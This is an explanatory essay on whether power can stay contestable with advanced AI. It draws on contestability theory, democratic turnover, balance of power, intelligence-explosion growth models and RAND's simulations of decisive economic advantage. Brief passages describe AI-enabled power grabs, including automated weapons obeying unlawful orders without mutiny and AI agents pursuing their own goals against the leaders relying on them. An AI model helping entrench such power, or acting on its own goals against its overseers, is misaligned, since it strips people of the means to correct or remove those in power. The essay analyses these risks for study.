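# Can power remain contestable in an age of advanced AI?

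## What it means for power to be contestable, and what has ended dominance before

Power is contestable when rivals still have a real chance of displacing a dominant actor and can survive the losses involved in trying. The dominant actor, or incumbent, may be a firm, a ruler, a party or a state. Economists gave "contestable" its technical sense around 1980, in a theory about how the threat alone of new competitors restrains an established firm. Political philosophers have long worked on the related problem of how to keep rulers removable, and diplomats on how to stop one state from dominating the rest.

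Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have given these old problems a new form. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case, in which a single actor or small group uses AI to disempower most people and entrenches itself in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Whether that could happen depends partly on what has prevented it so far, which is mostly unrelated to computers.

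The usual definition of power comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. Power in this sense is a matter of degree, and it can rest on money, votes, guns or loyal followers. Contestability concerns how likely those who resist are to prevail one day, and how much they would lose by trying.

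Power can be contestable without anyone contesting it. The owner of the only shop in a village may face no competitor for thirty years and still keep prices low, because a neighbour could open a second shop next month. A dictator may face riots every summer and have no chance of falling, so his power is contested but not contestable. Contestability depends on what would happen if a challenger made a serious attempt, which makes counting protests, lawsuits or rival firms a poor test. What the challenger would suffer matters as much as its chance of success. A country that could stop a stronger neighbour only through a nuclear exchange that destroys both has a way to resist, but it could not survive using it.

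### The threat of entry in markets

*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) set out the economic theory, which Baumol had developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. Earlier economists had tended to judge a market by the number of firms in it, from one at worst to a great many at best. Baumol and his colleagues looked at the firms that might enter. They defined a market as perfectly contestable if entry is free and exit costs nothing. Entry is free if a newcomer has no disadvantage against the incumbent in technique or in the quality that buyers perceive, even if entering is expensive. Exit costs nothing if a departing firm can recover what it spent to enter, apart from ordinary wear, by selling its equipment or using it elsewhere.

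Suppose a monopolist in such a market charges more than its costs, including a normal return on capital. A newcomer can produce the same output at the same cost, price it slightly lower, take the customers and collect most of the profit. If the monopolist then cuts its own price, the newcomer can sell its equipment and leave without a loss. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. Any excess profit or waste invites it, since a more efficient newcomer could undercut a wasteful incumbent, so in the long run even a monopolist earns no more than a normal profit.

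The result is stronger with two or more sellers. Two firms can be enough for ideal pricing, because price must then equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose firms A and B both sell at a price p above marginal cost MC. A newcomer can charge slightly less than p, take all of A's customers plus a small number ε of B's, and earn roughly ε(p − MC) on top of the profit that A was making. A contestable monopolist has some reason to behave well but might not, because a newcomer has no second firm to take the extra customers from, and selling more could push the price down for the whole market.

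Baumol said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and he offered the idea mainly as a benchmark. He also found a case in which openness to challenge does harm. When durable equipment is cheaper to produce on a large scale, rivals can in the long run displace the lowest-cost producer even though their entry wastes resources.

The standard objection is that real entrants sink money they cannot get back. A railway company cannot move its tunnels if a route fails, whereas an airline can fly a leased aircraft somewhere else. Amavilah (2012), in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig’s Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, a summary of early reactions, reports that the economists William Brock and Michael Spence doubted that all firms have the same technology, that entrants sink no costs, and that incumbents react more slowly than entrants do. If an incumbent can cut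 its price on the day a rival opens, the rival has no time to profit and loses whatever it has sunk. A rival that foresees this stays away, and the incumbent can keep its high price. Another economist, Richard Gilbert, concluded that potential competition is important but perhaps less so than the theory implies.

The word "contestable" has since entered European law in the full title of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which concerns "contestable and fair markets". Despite the objection, we can still ask of any dominant position how much a challenger would lose by trying and failing. A firm that tries to train a leading AI model and fails may lose a great deal. It can resell its chips or rent them out, but it cannot recover the electricity and research time spent on a model nobody buys.

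### Removable governments

In politics, people who challenge those in power and fail can go to prison. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) asked how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He thought this question should replace "Who should rule?", which political theorists had asked since Plato. His answer was a constitution under which a majority vote can dismiss the government. He did not claim that majorities are usually right, and he called the procedure very imperfect, but it gives people a way to correct a mistake about who should rule.

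That leaves a puzzle. Why would a government with an army at its command leave office because it lost a count? Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, an essay of 1999, answered with a deliberately bare model. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist, lets a coin decide who governs. In each round the winner takes a share x of the pie, more than half, and the loser gets 1 − x. The chance that the incumbent wins the next toss is e. Staying inside the system is then worth

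D_W = x + V_W(e; x) to the winner, and

D_L = (1 − x) + V_L(1 − e; x) to the loser,

where V stands for the present value of all later rounds. Write R_W and R_L for what each side expects from violent conflict. Both sides obey the coin if D_W > R_W and D_L > R_L. Nobody in the model is public-spirited. Losers put up with a bad round because they may win later, and winners toss the coin again because refusing would start a fight.

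In an invented example, the winner gets 0.7 of the pie each round, and both sides value each round at 90% of the one before. With a fair coin, the loser's prospects are worth 4.8 pies. If the coin favours the incumbent 95% of the time, they are worth about 3.9. A loser who expects 4.2 from rebellion will therefore accept defeat if the coin is fair and rebel if it is loaded. If rebellion is hopeless, and so worth nothing to the loser, the loser will obey however unfair the coin is, and a winner who knows this has no selfish reason to toss it again.

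Przeworski described the danger in general terms. He argued that voting can replace fighting as long as each side's strength roughly depends on its numbers, because everyone can then tell from the vote count who would probably win a fight. Once fighting becomes "professionalized and technical", they can no longer tell this from the count.

He also explained why the two sides do not sign a contract that divides the pie for good. No contract covers every eventuality, so someone has to decide the unforeseen cases. If one side always decided, it could use that authority to weaken the other and gain even more authority. Przeworski called this "increasing returns to power". It is a political example of a compounding advantage, a lead that provides the means to extend it, and taking turns interrupts it.

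His data fit the argument. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. Causation could run in both directions, since a party may win two-thirds of the seats because the democracy is already failing.

Incumbents need some protection too. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (London School of Economics, 2014), Przeworski recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that the important question was what they would lose if defeated. A ruler who expects death or prison on leaving office has a strong reason to stay, so rules that make defeat survivable help keep power contestable.

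Governments can do a good deal between elections, so the philosopher Philip Pettit wants democracy to have a second dimension. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) compares citizens to an author when they elect a government and to an editor when they challenge its decisions. A newspaper editor can reject or amend an article, which Pettit calls interventional control. Writers who know this censor themselves, which is inhibitory control. The editor also shares responsibility for articles left unchanged, having had the power to stop them, and this is virtual control. The last two work much as Baumol's threat of entry does, through challenges that could be made but are not. They have the same weakness, because officials need not fear an appeal that is ruinous to bring or certain to fail.

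This rests on a view of freedom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates with slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, they have a good deal of it, even though he could start whipping them tomorrow. Pettit and other republicans call them unfree because they think freedom depends on the structure of the relationship, not on the master's mood. Critics reply that this is only a more obscure way of talking about security from interference. Pettit answers that even a reliably kind master still has power over his slaves, and that the remedy is to reduce that power, however good his character.

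The disagreement matters for AI because someone might sincerely promise to use overwhelming power well. People who agree with Pettit would still want a way to remove that power, while his critics could accept a sufficiently reliable guarantee that it would be used well, if anyone could provide one.

### The balance of power

States share no electorate, and no court can reliably enforce its verdicts on the strong ones, so the main check on dominance among them has been the balance of power. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the others, they arm themselves or join forces until an attack no longer looks worthwhile. This doesn't require goodwill, because a small state may join the weaker side out of fear that the stronger one, if it won, could turn on its own allies next. European diplomats wrote the principle into the treaties of Utrecht in 1713, which kept the crowns of France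 and Spain separate so that no king could rule both.

Balancing can fail. Each member of a coalition would rather let the others do the fighting, a frightened state may try to appease the aggressor, and states may recognize the danger too late. In ancient China, the state of Qin faced six major rivals, who allied against it more than once. Their alliances fell apart, and Qin had conquered all six by 221 BC, one after another. Coalitions take time to assemble, so they may fail to check a lead that grows faster than diplomats can negotiate.

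### Does dominance always end, or do advantages always stop growing?

Markets, democracies and systems of states all rest on the assumption that someone can eventually challenge whoever is ahead. The weaker version of this assumption is that every dominant position eventually ends, and the stronger version is that no advantage feeds its own growth without limit.

History supports the modest version well enough. Rome, the Abbasid caliphate and the East India Company are gone. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, builds on similar cases. They point out that early leads in oil and steel did not last, and that Marx expected the concentration of his own day to continue because he failed to foresee how liberal institutions would respond to it.

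But a dominant position can end even while the advantage behind it is still growing. Suppose two economies start at equal size, and one grows at 10% a year and the other at 5%. The ratio between them doubles about every fifteen years, so after fifty years the faster-growing one is about ten times as large. If its government then collapses in a quarrel over the succession, its dominance ends, as the modest version predicts. The rival, however, fell further behind in every one of those fifty years and did nothing to cause the collapse. People who died before the quarrel spent their lives under a power that no outsider could shift.

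The fall of an incumbent may not change much. Chinese dynasties rose and fell for more than two thousand years after the Qin conquest, but the office of emperor lasted until 1912. This comes close to what writers on AI call lock-in, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard to reverse. A leader's advantage can also stop growing without ever disappearing.

A list of fallen empires cannot settle whether power would stay contestable with advanced AI. The answer also depends on whether the advantage compounds, how long dominance would last, and whether anyone would still have the means to act when the chance came. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic way of restoring it, which excludes cases where people hand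 decisions to machines but can still take them back.

### Artificial general intelligence and the intelligence explosion

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model on data, using specialised chips in data centres, and then use more chips to run the trained model. Both the chips and the data centres are called compute. A developer can run as many copies of a model as it has compute for.

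Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the work people can do. A firm or government with AGI could add workers by adding compute, without having to recruit or persuade anyone. Earlier industrial leaders needed people in order to expand. An oil magnate could buy more wells, but still needed people to run them, and those people could strike, resign or start a competing business.

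An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI speeds up AI research. If AI systems did most of the work of proposing ideas, running experiments and keeping what works, better AI would make the research faster, and faster research would make better AI. This loop could start before AGI, since a system good only at AI research would be enough. Progress might not keep accelerating, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them, and even a clever researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. If it did, one developer could gain a huge advantage in capability, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That advantage would compound, because the developer could use its better AI to improve its AI faster than its rivals could improve theirs.

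### Six forces that have ended dominance

Diffusion can narrow a lead by helping followers, and diminishing returns can narrow it by slowing the leader. Workers and soldiers, coalitions of rivals, law, and death can bring down an incumbent even while its lead is still growing.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its developers to others, by trade, imitation, hiring, publication or theft. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, helped by designs that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to it. Diffusion might be weaker for AI if developers keep their best models in-house. It might also be stronger, because a spy can copy a model's file and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters.

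Diminishing returns set in when each additional unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T from about $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the mid-1920s. Lower prices increased sales, which paid for larger-scale production that lowered costs further. Eventually Ford could cut little more from the cost of an ageing design, and General Motors won over buyers who wanted more than a cheap car. Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927. An intelligence explosion would delay diminishing returns in AI as long as each improvement made the next one easier, although shortages of chips or electricity could bring them back.

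Rulers have also depended on other people to work and to fight. In Petrograd in March 1917, strikers filled the streets, the soldiers ordered to suppress them mutinied, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* warns that automated weapons could follow unlawful orders with no risk of mutiny. But Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with their own goals might come into conflict with the leaders who rely on them.

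Rivals can balance a dominant power by forming a coalition. Napoleon dominated continental Europe until Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden combined to defeat him at Leipzig in October 1813, and he abdicated the following April. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could make the leader too strong for such a coalition to challenge, as Stead and Hobbs fear. But AI might also help a coalition hold together if it made it easier to check that members were keeping their promises.

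Law can end dominance that competitors have failed to end, as when the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. This works only if the incumbent cannot defy the state that enforces the ruling. The researcher Rose Hadshar said in an interview that checks and balances which evolved at human speed may not work at AI speeds, but regulators could also use AI to detect violations sooner.

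Death removes rulers no one else could remove, and the succession often undoes what they built. Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England after the civil wars of the 1640s, died in September 1658. His son Richard held power for less than a year, and the monarchy returned in May 1660. Stead and Hobbs raise the possibility that values embedded in AI systems could persist even if a leader dies or a society's beliefs gradually change.

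## How to test whether a lead closes or compounds

Diffusion and diminishing returns close a lead only if they work faster than the leader pulls away. Whether they do depends on how each economy's growth responds to its own size and on how much it gains from the other's discoveries. The size of the lead today does not settle the outcome, since two economies at 60 to 40 could end up level, keep that ratio indefinitely, or drift so far apart that the smaller one hardly matters.

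### Constant and rising growth rates

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays the same from year to year. If one economy produces 60 units a year and another produces 40, the larger stays 1.5 times the size of the smaller for as long as both grow at 3% a year.

Superexponential growth means that the percentage rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. A simple version is the hyperbolic law

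Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years and k is a constant. Under this law the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy with twice the output grows at twice the rate. Take k = 1/6000. The larger economy starts out growing at 1% a year and the smaller at 0.67%, a difference few people would notice. After 90 years they produce 600 and 100 units, and the ratio has risen from 1.5 to 6. After 99 years they produce 6,000 and about 118, and the ratio is 51.

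The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100. That is impossible, so the law could hold only until something ran short. Growth of this kind is also hard to start. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, a feedback loop can produce it only if the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

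The argument for superexponential growth after AGI starts from the ability to add workers by building chips and robots. These workers would produce more output to spend on more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, conclude that full automation of production would raise the growth rate dramatically. But growth is superexponential only if the rate keeps rising. If robots copied themselves once a year with no change in design, output would double every year. That growth would be very fast but still exponential, and the ratio between two such economies would stay the same.

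For the rate to keep rising, technology has to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops that could make this happen: progress in one research field helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite growth. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops within AI could sustain accelerating progress on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for greater chip production. These odds are judgements about a situation nobody has observed.

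### Lags in time and gaps in capability

The smaller of the two hyperbolic economies takes 50 years to grow from 40 units to 60, the larger one's starting size, and from then on it repeats the larger one's history exactly. It stays 50 years behind throughout, yet by year 99 the ratio of their sizes has grown from 1.5 to 51.

Something similar can happen over months in AI. Suppose a rival developer always matches the leader's best model six months late. If capability doubles every year, six months is half a doubling, and the leader's current model is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, six months contain six doublings, and the factor is 64. (Capability here has to be something one can sensibly double, such as the amount of research a system can do in a day.)

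A lag in months measures a lead well only while the pace of progress is steady. If the lag is constant, the ratio between leader and follower grows while progress speeds up, levels off when the pace does, and shrinks if progress slows. For a leader six months ahead, a 64-fold advantage falls to 1.4-fold if doubling slows to once a year again. Adopting a single improvement late also has a limited effect. If one country's growth jumps from 3% to 20% a year and another's makes the same jump ten years later, the ratio between them rises by a factor of about 4.6 over that decade. This is a large loss for the second country, but it stops compounding once both grow at the same rate.

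A follower that copies may also shorten the lag. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on pausing AI development, distinguishes the capability gap and the calendar lag from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In Gan's model the follower advances each month by

a + δG,

where a is progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes in a month. Copying is quick while there is a lot to copy, and it fades as the follower gets close. If the leader halts, the follower needs

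T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months to draw level, where u is the ratio of copied progress to its own progress at the moment of the halt.

If a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, u is about 3.9, meaning about 80% of the follower's progress came from copying. In a version of the model with accelerating progress, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these copying rates are derived from a scenario rather than measured.

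If the leader advances at a steady speed v, faster than the follower's own research speed a, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ, where δ is the rate of diffusion. Diffusion limits the gap but never puts the follower ahead. If the leader keeps accelerating, that limit keeps rising.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also worked on the six-year simulation, applies superexponential growth to whole countries. If larger economies grow faster, and countries neither trade nor copy each other, the country that starts with the largest economy eventually produces almost everything. This would require output to double every couple of years. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, or a factor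 of 128. Without attacking anyone, the leader would gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Davidson considers four objections to the economics but leaves out military action, including attacks by rivals who foresee this outcome.

A group of countries that trade freely grows more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world formed a free-trade bloc without it, the bloc would outgrow it. Under the hyperbolic law, with k as before, economies that start at 25 and 75 would reach about 37 and 6,000 after 79 years. A country that wants to outgrow the world must therefore first produce more than half of world output.

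Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70% of the world's output. The comparison is loose, because Britain went from roughly 1% to 8% over four centuries, and a small share is easier to multiply than a large one. But the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output, so a bloc could reach that point with a much smaller rise.

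No country is self-sufficient. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has learned over decades. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about nineteen months. He thinks a gradual separation, with no fall in output, is more plausible. His calculation for a sudden break assumes that it hurts everyone equally, but a country whose growth relied on foreign chips could lose more than its rivals and drop below half.

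Diffusion troubles Davidson most, because the leader has to make discoveries, while followers can copy them, even by training on the outputs of a model they pay to use. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's announcement included a graph of how o1's performance improved as it used more computing power to answer, and he thinks even this graph made such systems much easier for others to reproduce.

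He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology. AI supplies thinking, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are outside the United States. American firms would compete to sell AI that guides German workers in building better robots in German factories, and those robots could then build the next generation there. The US government could forbid such sales, but a ban would make the United States poorer in the short run and might send the customers to Chinese firms.

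How much this helps Germany depends on whose AI it can use. If American technology were advancing a hundred times faster than it does today, German engineers who needed a year to reverse-engineer a new robot would end up with an obsolete machine. If they had AI nearly as good as the Americans', copying might speed up along with invention. So diffusion could fail when it mattered most, during a short period in which only one country had the strongest systems. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) predicts that discoveries from current AI will reach America's rivals quickly, but that prediction is about models that rivals can often buy or approximate.

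The last objection is that forming a bloc to outgrow everyone else sets a precedent for splitting again. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, since they could be excluded next. Davidson gives several reasons they might join anyway. Some people take such risks, as coup plotters do, and AI might make a promise never to split again credible. He puts more weight on two other reasons. A shared ideology could hold a bloc of democracies together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of it from breaking away.

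He concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidates are an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, and a small group that has seized power and can forbid any trade it likes.

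A company would find it harder. It might start with $1 trillion of machinery, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and have nine months before a rival matched its AI. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its machinery every month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI. He later became less sceptical that a company could overtake, because the race might begin after an intelligence explosion in software, when far better AI could design the machines.

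Even a country with 90% of world output could lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests it might first claim the energy and materials of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took 90% of the rest would still have most of the resources after its technical advantage had gone.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

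Davidson mostly treats an economy as a single number that grows. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, instead models several leads that can reinforce one another. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. The definition concerns whether the gap is growing, so even a small lead can meet it.

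There are two economies, a leader and a follower. The technology gap Δx is how much better the leader's methods and AI are. The deployment gap Δz is how much more AI labour it uses. The hardware gap Δh is how much more computing infrastructure it has to run that AI. All three are differences of logarithms, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap Δy is Δx + Δz, so a leader with twice the technology and three times the effective labour is six times as rich.

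Three equations give the speed at which each gap widens per year:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + βΔz̄

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)⁺

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. Each λ measures how the size of a gap affects its own growth. If λx is −0.14, imitation and other catching up would by themselves halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, as in an intelligence explosion.

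The other terms link the gaps. The leader learns from using its AI at a rate β, and better technology makes further deployment worthwhile at a rate ρ. Income pays for hardware at a rate μ. The τ term acts as a brake only when deployment has outrun hardware. The bar over Δz in the top line marks the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps, because a country learns nothing from AI it lacks the chips to run.

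Once the head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the lead shrinks only if both of these hold:

λx + λz < 0

λxλz > βρ

When λx and λz are both negative, the upper condition always holds, so the lower one determines whether the lead closes. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz). If this last number is below 1, the lead shrinks with each pass around the loop and dies away, but if it is above 1, the lead grows with each pass. If λx is positive and λz negative, their product is negative and cannot exceed βρ, so the lead grows whatever the other values are.

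Sytsma illustrates the difference with two invented cases. In the "development flywheel", technology and deployment gaps both fade fairly fast (λx = λz = −0.2), but learning from use and the pull of better technology on deployment are very strong (β = ρ = 0.9). Because βρ (0.81) is larger than λxλz (0.04), the lead keeps growing even though followers copy constantly. In the "scaling wall", the gaps fade slightly faster (λx = λz = −0.25) and the links are weak (β = 0.05, ρ = 0.1). Here βρ (0.005) is smaller than λxλz (0.0625), so the lead closes, eventually halving about every four years.

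A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel but may not stop it. Deployment can then grow only as fast as the leader builds data centres, which it pays for out of its higher income. With fast investment, the lead shrinks if λx + λh + μ is negative and λx(λh + μ) exceeds βμ. In the flywheel case, λh = −0.2 and μ = 0.1, so λx(λh + μ) is 0.02 while βμ is 0.09, and the gap still widens, though far more slowly. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. Slow investment in other kinds of capital delays the growth of the income gap, but the follower still falls behind if the loop between technology and deployment is already unstable.

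Leads in this model can grow much faster than in ordinary divergence. When two economies grow at different but steady rates, the ratio between them is multiplied by the same factor every year. In Sytsma's unstable cases, the logarithm of the ratio grows exponentially, so the ratio is squared at regular intervals. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would stop growing at some very large but finite size.

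### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years in each run. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with fast or slow investment, and counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in twenty years.

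| Head start | Lead closes, fast investment | Lead closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold, and after twenty years the leader was on average only 30% richer. A longer head start made large gaps more common by year 20 but hardly changed how often the lead closed, because the feedback determines whether a lead grows or closes.

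About half of the runs (2,024) reached the 100-fold gap. In 1,942 of them, λx was positive, meaning that AI progress reinforced itself. The hardware moat produced the gap in another 80, and the flywheel produced it in the remaining two. In a shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

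The flywheel is rare even though its condition is easy to meet. Over Sytsma's ranges, βρ averages 0.25, while λxλz cannot exceed about 0.11 when both are negative. Hardware usually stops the flywheel, because deployment soon outgrows the available chips. The outcome then depends on how much income goes into building more.

The overall finding that about half of the runs reached a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with self-reinforcing progress, and with his other ranges every such run must diverge. About 78% of these runs reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 others. If only one run in five had begun with a positive λx, the same two rates would have produced a 100-fold gap in about 20% of runs. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the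 effects of self-reinforcing progress than about its likelihood.

Sytsma calculates the top of that range from the recent pace of AI software progress, a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, or a doubling every six months. Sytsma assumes that automated research quadruples this rate for the leader alone, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. The leader's extra progress is then three times the original rate, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. But this is how much the gap grows each year, whereas λx in the equation multiplies the gap that already exists. The two agree only when the logarithmic technology gap is 1, which is about a 2.7-fold lead. At larger gaps, the leader in the model pulls away faster than the calculation supports.

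The bottom of Sytsma's range for λx draws on studies of how quickly past research loses its value, which economists usually put at about 15% a year. Gan's 10.6% a month would correspond to a λx of about −1.3, more than four times as strong as the fastest diffusion Sytsma considers. The two models measure technology differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, with diffusion that fast and middling values for the other parameters, λxλz would be slightly larger than βρ and the flywheel would not turn.

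Sytsma acknowledges that he had no precedent for the ranges he chose for β and ρ, both 0 to 1. The range for μ runs from a few tenths of a percent of world output, which is today's spending on cloud infrastructure, to 10%, a wartime effort. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, that it does what its operators intend, and that the parameters stay fixed for twenty years. If people still did much of the work, the feedback through deployment would be weaker. The model leaves out allies and third countries, although coalitions have often stopped dominant powers.

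### Acting early and acting forcefully

Sytsma then reran the 2,024 races with a follower that responds once the leader is five times as rich. He tried two policies. "Full-stack denial" represents efforts to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, such as tight controls on advanced chips. "Ecosystem containment" represents efforts to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, such as common standards and procurement rules. The table shows the share of these races in which the income gap was still below 100-fold at year 20.

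| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where progress reinforced itself, even strong denial usually failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. This is partly because Sytsma limited how strong the policy could be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive values he drew average about 0.25, so λx stayed positive in most of these races. A policy that could stop the leader's research altogether would do better, but to impose it, a follower would need control of something the leader could not do without,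 such as a vital part of the chip supply.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing progress, strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of races if it began early, roughly twice its success rate if it began at the fivefold gap. Some of those successes may only be delays, because a race counts as a success if the gap is below 100-fold at year 20, even if the gap is still widening. The conclusion looks weaker without self-reinforcing progress. In that case, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and a strong policy begun at the fivefold gap succeeded three times as often as a weak one.

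To act early, a government needs to know whether a lead will close or compound, and the size of the lead is a poor guide. Sytsma gave the flywheel, the scaling wall and his other invented cases the same six-month head start, and their gaps followed the same path during those six months, diverging only afterwards. He therefore recommends watching the strength of the feedback: how fast AI use is spreading through the leader's economy, how much of the resulting income goes into more hardware, and how much the models improve from being used. A government would also need to know how quickly followers copy the leader, to judge whether this feedback outweighs diffusion. If it waits to see whether the gap grows, it won't know whether it needs to act while the lead is smallest.

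## How far ahead the leading AI developers and countries are now

In late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the most capable AI models. The best models that anyone can download come mostly from China and are some months behind. That lag is about as long as the shortest head starts in Sytsma's simulations, where the length of the head start hardly affected whether others caught up. So the size of the present gaps matters less than whether being ahead is starting to help the leaders get further ahead.

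### The leading companies

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general ability into an Intelligence Index. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. That month, five companies, including Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests. By November 13, Google had taken first place on the index with Gemini 4 Carbon and then lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

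The leader is different on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the week to November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up. A 24-point difference means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 53% of the time. Fable 5.2 also tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a model several versions older, so Arena scores barely reflect improvements that are obvious on hard tests.

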